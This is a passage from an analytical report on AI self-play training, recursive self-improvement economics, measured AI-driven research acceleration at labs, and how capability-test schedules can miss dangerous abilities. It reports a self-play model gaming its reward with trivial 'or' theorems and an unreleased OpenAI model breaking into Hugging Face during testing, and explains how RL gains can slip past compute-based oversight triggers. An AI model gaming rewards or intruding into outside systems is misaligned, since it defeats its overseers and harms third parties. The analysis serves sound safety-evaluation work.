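Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three sizes of a model already specialized in programming. Average scores on outside coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 percentage points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model appeared to level off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 steps. Larger models gained more, but three sizes are too few to establish a scaling law, and the researchers did not forecast the gains.

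The "zero" in the name refers only to the practice problems. The models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, and the gains depended heavily on the starting model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from a different model family, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from RL on human-made mathematics problems. Much of the improvement may also have come from abilities the models already had, as in the experiments with random rewards. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) studied the same method, partly to find out whether it produces reasoning beyond the original model's capacity. A later paper on self-play cites this study as evidence that models trained with such methods do not keep learning over long periods.

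Other systems show the same difficulty. According to *J-Zero* (2026), two earlier self-play methods, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked in their second round and then declined. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes such declines to a lack of variety that is easy to miss. Problems can differ within one round but repeat those of earlier rounds, or be worded differently but require the same reasoning. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), describes research that treats collapse as the default unless a system both controls which problems enter training and ties its rewards to something outside the model.

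J-Zero itself improved in every round through the tenth, by 9.5 points on tests with checkable answers and 11.2 on tests without them. It trains the judge along with the model that writes the problems and the one that solves them. In the gap model, this should help $v$ keep up with $u$. The result shows that the early plateaus were avoidable, but the gap model with $m$ slightly below 1 would also start with ten rounds of steady improvement.

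### A longer run in mathematics

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible, with Lean checking every proof. For each theorem the model had not yet proved, a second copy generated an easier, related one for practice. A third copy, the Guide, scored the generated theorem for relevance and clarity.

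Without the Guide, the inventor learned to exploit its reward. Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems. These theorems gave the model more problems to practice on but were less useful for proving the targets. Lean still checked the proofs correctly, but even a perfect checker does not prevent this kind of failure, because it checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is worth proving.

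With the Guide, the share of target theorems proved at least once rose smoothly. After 6.3 million attempts, the model had proved more of them than a model almost 100 times larger could with four attempts per theorem. Bailey and colleagues fitted the same S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues had used for RL. The curve's ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The ceiling with the Guide was also 7% higher than for ordinary RL, which used no invented theorems. Even so, the curve implies that about a third of the theorems would remain unproved however long the run continued.

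When the researchers refitted the curve without the last 30% of the data, the estimated ceiling fell by only 1.6%. This is fairly good evidence that the curve was predictable near the end, although the test extends the data by a factor of only about 1.4 and was done after the run. The measure also makes a smooth curve more likely, because a theorem counts as proved forever after one success, so the total cannot fall even if the model gets worse. The model's success rate in eight new attempts also rose steadily, however, which shows that it was still improving.

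In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) reach a more optimistic theoretical result. They treat theorems as points in a network and prove that a system that invents and proves theorems can expand its set of proved theorems exponentially if the network is well connected. But the number of proved theorems is a poor measure of ability, since many could be trivial or needlessly complicated, so Chen and Li also propose a way to make the invented theorems more diverse. They do not show that current models meet the assumptions behind the proof.

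Evidence from software engineering covers fewer rounds. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) has agents insert bugs into real programs and then repair them, without bug reports or tests written by people. *SWE-growth* (2026) adds a teacher model and trains the bug-inserting agent to choose more useful bugs. In the second round, this method solved 32.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a test of long software-engineering tasks, 2.8 points more than self-play without the teacher. Two rounds are too few to show whether progress is leveling off, and the teacher adds knowledge from outside the loop.

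### Smooth loss without human data

All these language models were first pretrained on human data. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) used no human data and started with two untrained networks. One wrote programs in a very simple language, and the other learned to predict the programs' output one byte at a time. RL rewarded the first network for programs that would teach the second something related to what it had recently been learning. A program that produced random bytes would therefore get little reward, even though its output was hard to predict.

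The researchers then tested the second network on human text, images, speech, music and DNA. Neither network had trained on any of these. The second network's loss fell as a power law with a floor as self-play compute increased. Except on DNA, the exponents were broadly similar across the kinds of data and comparable to those from training directly on such data. When the programs came from a fixed random distribution instead, the loss fell much more slowly.

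This result is evidence against one part of the regime argument, that pretraining loss is smooth because the text stays the same. The loss still fell smoothly when the training data changed constantly in response to the model. The experiment kept the other two features of pretraining, a signal at every token and an average over many small predictions, so these may matter more.

The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and Cowsik and colleagues fitted the curves to completed runs. They also used the loss on some human text and DNA to choose the training settings, though not to train the networks. Self-play of this kind can teach general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, but not facts about the world. The researchers therefore expect the loss to level off at a higher value than it would with real data, and do not regard the method as a replacement for real data.

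## When AI does the research

Self-play changes a model's training data but not its training method. In automated research, AI systems also work on the method, so the systems that research produces help with later research. People did nearly all the research during the years of smooth pretraining progress, so the record from those years does not show how strong this feedback loop would be. It can still help estimate one number that the loop's strength depends on.

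### The feedback equation

The usual starting point is a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. Let $A$ be software efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the training compute. Let $R$ be research input, such as the work of researchers and the compute they use for experiments. Efficiency then improves at the rate

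$$\frac{dA}{dt}=cR^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra research helps at any one time. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If it is zero, the tenth doubling of efficiency takes no more research than the first. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research, which means that $\beta$ was above zero.

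Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of efficiency, $g=cR^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. If research input grows at a steady rate $n$, $g$ stays constant only when $\lambda n=\beta g$, so

$$g=rn,\qquad r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

If the return to research, $r$, is 1.2, each doubling of research input eventually brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency. Efficiency follows a smooth exponential as long as companies increase research input exponentially.

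Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, $R$ is proportional to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which equals $A^{\beta(r-1)}$. Growth speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if $r$ is below 1. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take when $\beta$ is 1 and the first takes six months.

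| $r$ | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |

The second doubling ends after about 13, 12 and 11 months respectively, so after a year it would be hard to tell which path a company was on. When $r$ is 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that efficiency becomes infinite after 46 months. That is impossible, so either $r$ would have to fall or something outside the equation would have to stop the growth.

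Progress can still surge when $r$ is below 1. Suppose a company replaces its researchers with AI systems that do 100 times as much work. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, efficiency immediately grows ten times as fast. After that, $r$ determines whether the pace rises or fades.

### Estimating the return from past progress

Since $g=rn$, a forecaster can estimate $r$ by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This estimate is the main thing we can learn about automated research from past smoothness. It requires a good measure of research input, and it is useful for forecasting only if $r$ stays the same after AI takes over the research.

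Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that pretraining efficiency has tripled each year. The effect of full automation also depends on how fast research input grew over the same period, which the efficiency curve doesn't show, however smooth it is. If input grew 2.5-fold a year, $r$ was $\ln 3/\ln 2.5$, or about 1.2, and full automation would cause accelerating growth. If input grew fourfold a year, $r$ was only about 0.8, and growth would fade.

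Published figures are consistent with either conclusion. According to estimates gathered by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, and the compute used to train models four- to fivefold. Estimates of efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold a year, for pretraining at the largest scales, to tenfold, for the whole development process. The table gives $r$ for several combinations of these estimates.

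| Yearly growth in efficiency | Input grows 2.5-fold | Input grows 3.3-fold | Input grows 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Most of the evidence also comes from pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of training compute are uncertain for models released since 2024, when companies began to rely heavily on RL. Better RL methods may be easier to find because the field is younger, or harder to test because each run gives less information. Either would change $r$. The division is exact only while efficiency grows at a constant rate, and Cunningham and colleagues do not expect that to continue if feedback becomes strong.

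### The argument for a software intelligence explosion

The best-known argument that $r$ exceeds 1 comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. They argue that companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would suddenly speed up, and might then keep accelerating.

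To find out whether it would, they compare growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a program at a given level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months. Across several fields, they find that efficiency has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, so $r$ is probably above 1. They conclude that the first systems able to automate AI development could plausibly create dramatically more advanced ones within months. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, because the acceleration comes from ordinary improvements that feed back into research.

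Their choice of input favors that conclusion. The compute available for experiments grew along with the number of researchers. If extra experiments produced some of the gains, crediting them all to people overestimates $r$.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, expects a smaller effect. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, a year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates, rather than ten or more. He puts the probability of a much larger explosion at 10% to 20% and says he could change his mind completely. His guess is still a large departure from the trend. Training compute now grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold. If his years of progress include that growth in compute, and hardware stays fixed, software would have to improve about 7 to 12 times as fast as it does now.

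*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper he co-wrote, makes a related argument about science and technology as a whole. It estimates that inference compute grows about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of its use about tenfold, so the research AI can do grows 25-fold a year, while human research grows by less than 5%. If AI research came to equal human research and both trends continued, the total would be 13 times as large a year later. The paper forecasts that this growth would bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

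This forecast of sudden change depends on smooth trends continuing, so a forecaster who thinks the trends in AI will not continue after a change of regime has less reason to accept it. The paper itself forecasts that the combined growth of training compute and efficiency will slow over the next decade, from more than tenfold a year to about fivefold.

### Compute for experiments

The most common objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and software alone cannot supply more chips. The feedback equation can account for this limit by making research input proportional to $A^{\phi}$ instead of $A$. Growth then accelerates only if $r\phi$ is above 1.

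Suppose that intellectual work and experimental compute matter equally, so that research input is the square root of their product. If AI multiplies the work by four but compute stays fixed, research input only doubles, so $\phi$ is 0.5. If $r$ is 1.2, then $r\phi$ is 0.6 and progress fades, although it would have accelerated without the compute bottleneck. For progress to accelerate at this value of $r$, $\phi$ would have to exceed 0.83.

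The bottleneck may also tighten over time. If testing each idea takes a certain amount of compute that no amount of thought can replace, extra AI researchers eventually add nothing and $\phi$ falls to zero. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far AI companies can substitute researchers for compute, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues report that the findings were inconclusive.

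Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If doubling efficiency halves the compute per experiment, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and $\phi$ returns to 1. They add that training runs, which take months today, could also become shorter as efficiency improves.

That works only if cheap experiments are informative about expensive models. Some evidence suggests that they often are not. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that pretraining efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scales and 2.5-fold at the largest. Researchers who ran only small experiments could miss many of the gains, and a company that stopped adding compute might be unable to use some improvements it had already found. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

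$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

where $C$ is ability and $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms make no difference until the company gets more compute. In that case software efficiency could keep accelerating while ability stood still.

The number of chips can also grow, because better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues include this second loop in a fuller version of their model. This loop is slower than the software loop because companies have to build data centers and obtain power for them.

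### Work that AI cannot do, and limits to efficiency

Human work, like compute, could limit how fast AI speeds up research. If AI makes 90% of research work instantaneous but people do the remaining 10% as slowly as before, research becomes at most ten times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. At 99%, the limit is a hundred times. A steady rise in the share of automated work can therefore have little effect on speed for a long time and a very large effect near the end. According to The Decoder, human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

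The company also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, analyzed what this implies for research output, though some of his colleagues dispute his analysis. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck and used to take half of everyone's time, faster coding alone can at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase would mean that the other work used to take no more than an eighth of the time, that AI has sped it up too, or that people now spend less effort on each piece of code. Only the first two explanations would clearly imply a similar gain in research output.

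Parts of the software may also approach a physical or mathematical limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, if a piece of low-level code uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as efficient. An AI system may also be good at improving only one part of the process. Suppose training has two necessary stages that cost the same, and AI helps with only one. Making that stage ten times cheaper reduces the total cost by 45%, and making it free reduces it by 50%.

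Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress accelerates while AI works through the improvements it is suited to make, then slows until AI can make the rest. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making trained models run faster, and smaller gains in network design. $r$ might be well above 1 when measured during the spurt, but extrapolating from it would give a badly mistaken forecast.

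The acceleration might also be limited to certain abilities. Automating research requires models that are good at research, but a model could become much better at optimizing code without becoming much better at work that programs cannot easily check. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a breakthrough in one area could spread to others.

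### How strong the loop is now

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used their model to estimate whether AI had begun to drive its own acceleration. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in outside inputs, such as human labor and chips. This condition is weaker than full automation combined with unlimited growth, and such an acceleration could in principle begin while people still did part of the research.

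In the notation above, they needed to know whether $r\phi$ exceeded 1. They set $r$ to 1, assuming that efficiency and research input both tripled each year. They then split $\phi$ into how much a better algorithm raises a model's ability and how much a more able model adds to research. For the first part, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute increases by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). They assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. For $r\phi$ to reach 1, each additional point would then have to increase research effort by about 15%, since $0.15\times 6.5$ is roughly 1.

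The second part is based on very little data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In the meantime, engineers at Anthropic had reported in a company survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, because $1.09^{16}$ is about 4.

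This was below the required 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seemed to be strengthening. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which supports their conclusion. But the conclusion also depends on the value they assumed for $r$. At 9% per point, growth would accelerate if $r$ were above about 1.7, and some published estimates of efficiency growth imply values that high. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

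In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This is rapid growth in an input, so it lowers the estimate of $r$ unless efficiency also grows faster, though Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. If this compute made up just 5% of research spending and grew 100-fold while everything else grew at the old rate, research input would have grown 2.1-fold in the half-year instead of 1.7-fold. With efficiency still tripling each year, $r$ would be 0.73 instead of 1. OpenAI has not published the share, so outsiders cannot do this calculation properly. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

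### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has published the most detailed measure of how much research AI does, based on its own work. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figures use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy and is explained in Raj's *AI is now building AI*. AI "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. One level down, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of the work under close direction. AI at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work, and none of the measured areas was fully autonomous.

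According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages from July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so the result depends on Claude's judgement of its own role. A list based on July's work may also include tasks that people would not have bothered with before AI made them easy.

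The index measures the share of work, not the speed of research. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work.

Two readings also don't determine a trend. If the share rises by another 25 percentage points in six months, it will be about 51% in February 2027. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve, with the odds growing at the same rate as before, it will be about 92%. The blogger thezvi relays an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. That is a possible reading of the data, but the last few percent may be much harder to reach than the first 25%.

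### From "not yet" to about twofold

In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR read both versions and calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up 1.97-fold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

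METR investigated AI progress at Anthropic from August to October. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable alternative analyses of the benchmark scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

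Self-reports suggest a much larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If these figures are accurate, most of the extra work did not lead to faster progress, perhaps because experiments had to wait for compute. It is at least as likely that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In a wider survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated the benefit.

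The polls do matter for Cunningham and colleagues' earlier calculation. If productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the newer model, and the newer model scored less than five points higher on the index, the gain would exceed 15% per point. The loop might then already be strong enough to sustain itself, but only if reported productivity is a good measure of total research effort, which also includes experiments.

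The pace could double even with $r\phi$ well below 1 if a company suddenly added a large AI workforce, but growth would then gradually return to a slower rate. To tell whether $r\phi$ is above 1, observers would have to see whether the pace kept rising by more than the growth in staff, chips and spending could explain. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that was likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its current one.

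Outsiders can check little of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed with many of the conclusions. He defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, and promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks.

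The acceleration surprised some well-informed forecasters. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt had good reasons to expect continuous progress, and Anthropic's benchmark scores may well have risen continuously. But neither continuity nor the pretraining record gave him a precise estimate of how strongly AI would feed back into research.

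## What follows for capability tests as a warning

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer system. A test result is a useful warning only if it comes early enough for the company to improve its security or stop training. The first testing schedules relied on ability rising predictably with compute. RL weakened that assumption, and the companies have since removed the compute-based triggers from their policies, partly for other reasons.

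### Testing at fixed steps in compute

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute rose fourfold, even partway through training. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning somewhat below the level of ability that worried the company, and aimed for a safety buffer of a sixfold rise in effective compute.

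Suppose a model first triggers the warning at 1 unit of effective compute and becomes dangerous at 6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests it just below 1 unit, finds nothing, and tests it again just below 4. The second test triggers the warning when the model would still need about 1.5 times as much compute to become dangerous. Anthropic would then pause training unless it already had the necessary security. But it can choose the right buffer only if it knows how much ability a sixfold rise in compute adds, which requires ability to rise predictably with compute.

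OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a smaller step between tests. OpenAI planned to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It also planned to forecast risks, because stronger security takes time to build. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi wrote that the biggest danger in this approach was that OpenAI might fail to anticipate what was coming in the most dangerous cases, where progress was discontinuous.

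### How RL could slip past a compute trigger

Khatri and colleagues report that the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. If the pretraining took 100 units, quadrupling the RL from 3.75 to 15 units would raise the total from 103.75 to 115, or about 11%. A trigger based on raw total compute would not fire at either company's step. RL would have to grow about 29-fold to double the total and 84-fold to quadruple it.

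A model's ability could change a great deal in the meantime. Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to their own runs, and the steepness, $B$, was usually close to 2. At that value, a fourfold rise in RL compute can take a model from 20% of its maximum gain to 80%. By the time RL compute had grown 29-fold, the model would have reached more than 99%.

This illustration combines two sources, and DeepSeek's model may have followed a different curve. On the flatter line in OpenAI's o1 chart, quadrupling RL compute adds only about ten percentage points to the pass rate.

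The example is also unfair to the companies' rules, because effective compute was meant to include more than raw compute. Anthropic defined it in 2023 as roughly the compute needed to train the same model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. A measure like this can reflect gains from RL. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 on Epoch AI's index, which Cunningham and colleagues' conversion equates to a 2.8-fold rise in effective compute. That rise would have met OpenAI's trigger but not Anthropic's.

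Effective compute was hard to measure during training. Anthropic's 2023 example was to track loss on a test set, which RL on checkable answers does not aim to reduce. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, using data related to the risks. It measured accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. The time limit therefore probably covered RL better than the fourfold rule did.

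The 2023 policy also covered what a model could do after further post-training, but only if that post-training cost less than 1% of the total training cost. RL on the scale of R1-Zero's would have exceeded that limit.

### What replaced the compute triggers

Anthropic loosened its schedule in October 2024. It extended the time limit from three months to six and dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer, but kept the fourfold trigger. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the three-month limit had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic also thought the science of testing was too immature for confident predictions about the size of the buffer.

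The company had already struggled to follow the original rules. In a review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk minimal for the time being because "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but added that it might need quantitative predictions in the future. It wrote this in October 2024, a month after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, so it was relying on smooth scaling just as RL was becoming a major source of ability.

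A critic in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a new round of tests was due, and wanted it to commit to testing at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update disputed the criticism.

Anthropic's policy, completely rewritten in February 2026, no longer has a compute trigger. The company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The trigger is now ability instead of compute, but the company has to notice a change in ability before the 30 days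 begin. Because these rules govern when Anthropic publishes, it may test more often than it reports.

OpenAI replaced its twofold trigger in April 2025. Under its new *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tests every frontier model before release, along with internal agents substantially more capable than earlier ones. It also tests a model during development if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. One reason OpenAI gave for the new framework was that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". This let it release better models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep pace, supported by occasional deeper studies.

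In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework again. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test run only before release would have come too late to prevent the breach.

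### Matching the remedy to the failure

No single change to the schedule covers every way a test can miss a dangerous ability.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retest when measured ability rises | RL adds ability with little extra compute | The score may stay at zero until a sudden gain |
| Retest after a fixed time | Better prompts and tools add ability without new training | A whole RL run may fit between two tests |
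| Test during RL runs | An ability appears and matures within one run | A sudden gain may still fall between tests |
| Register forecasts in advance | Staff explain away a break in the trend | Skills with scores near zero are hard to forecast |
| Sample many attempts | A rare success looks like inability | Long tasks make it expensive |
| Track research speed | Progress outruns a fixed interval | Estimates are uncertain and may come late |

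Testing during RL runs works well as a warning if ability follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose a run uses compute at a steady rate, $B$ is 2, and the model has made 20% of its maximum gain by day 10. It will have made 50% by day 20, 69% by day 30 and 80% by day 40. A test every ten days would show the rise well before it was complete.

Tests during development can affect training, as they did with OpenAI's Astra model. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that Astra's preliminary results were too strong to rule out its Critical level for cyberattacks. It had assessed earlier models at the lower High level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then paused RL for two weeks on models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also delayed its largest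 planned RL run while it did smaller-scale training and tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's new urgency to both Astra's results and the Hugging Face incident, so the tests were not the only reason for the pause.

Sudden gains are harder to catch. If a skill starts at one success in 10,000 attempts and follows the simple model of sudden learning, a developer would need about 370 evenly spaced tests to be sure that one fell within its rise from 10% to 90%. Sampling many attempts is more practical, because it can detect the skill while successes are still rare. If the pass rate is $p$, a 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes about

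$$n\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

attempts. Detecting a pass rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts, while a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a pass rate of about 2%. Large samples are expensive for long tasks, however. If each attempt takes a million tokens, 3,000 attempts take three billion, so a company might do this for only a few of the most important tasks.

Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its tests had not used even basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. An employee responding to criticism of the company's new policy conceded that those tests had significantly understated what the models could do, but wrote that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better methods would probably not have changed the conclusion. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability.

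Forecasts can also show when a familiar trend no longer applies. Anthropic's 2025 policy asked staff for informal forecasts of how much test results might improve before the next round. These forecasts would be more useful if staff recorded a numerical range before training, because nobody could adjust it after seeing the result. A score above the range would be a reason to test more often, even if the model was not yet dangerous. For example, someone who had recorded the range implied by the old trend on Epoch AI's index would have had strong evidence of a break in the trend when o1 came out, about three months after the first reasoning models.

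Both companies also treat faster research itself as a threshold. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level is that, for several months, generational improvements like the one from o1 to o3 take a fifth as long as they did in 2024. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. If a generation takes four weeks, as in the company's example, three generations could pass before OpenAI had three months of evidence. The leading indicator in OpenAI's framework is an AI agent with superhuman ability as a research scientist.

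Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the rate of progress, if automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. The company counts expected doublings as well as observed ones, which could give an earlier warning. It acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define in measurable terms. The threshold is also hard to apply, since METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether the rate had doubled.

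### How often to test

Someone who expects continuous progress, as Greenblatt does, could reply that frequent testing is enough. If ability never jumps, some interval between tests must be short enough to catch it on the way up, whether the gains come from pretraining, RL or automated research. This is correct, but the interval depends on how fast ability can rise. Let $M$ be the safety margin, $s$ the fastest rate at which ability might grow, $T$ the time between tests, and $R$ the time needed to complete a test and respond. The company has enough warning if

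$$T+R\leq\frac{M}{s}$$

Cunningham and colleagues' conversion puts Anthropic's original sixfold buffer at about 11.6 points on Epoch AI's index. At the industry's recent pace of 14 points a year, a model would take about ten months to cross it. Testing every six months would leave four months to analyze the results and improve security. If the pace doubled, the model could cross the buffer in five months, before the next test was due. Testing every three months would leave only two months to respond. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about one month for testing and the decision that followed.

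A particular ability can also rise much faster than the index, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did in 2026. Tests in March and September would have shown almost complete failure and then success on most of the benchmark, even if ability had risen continuously in between. To choose a safe interval between tests for a dangerous ability, a company needs to estimate how fast that ability can grow. It would have to base the estimate on similar skills in earlier RL runs, because the average trend doesn't show how fast a particular ability can grow.
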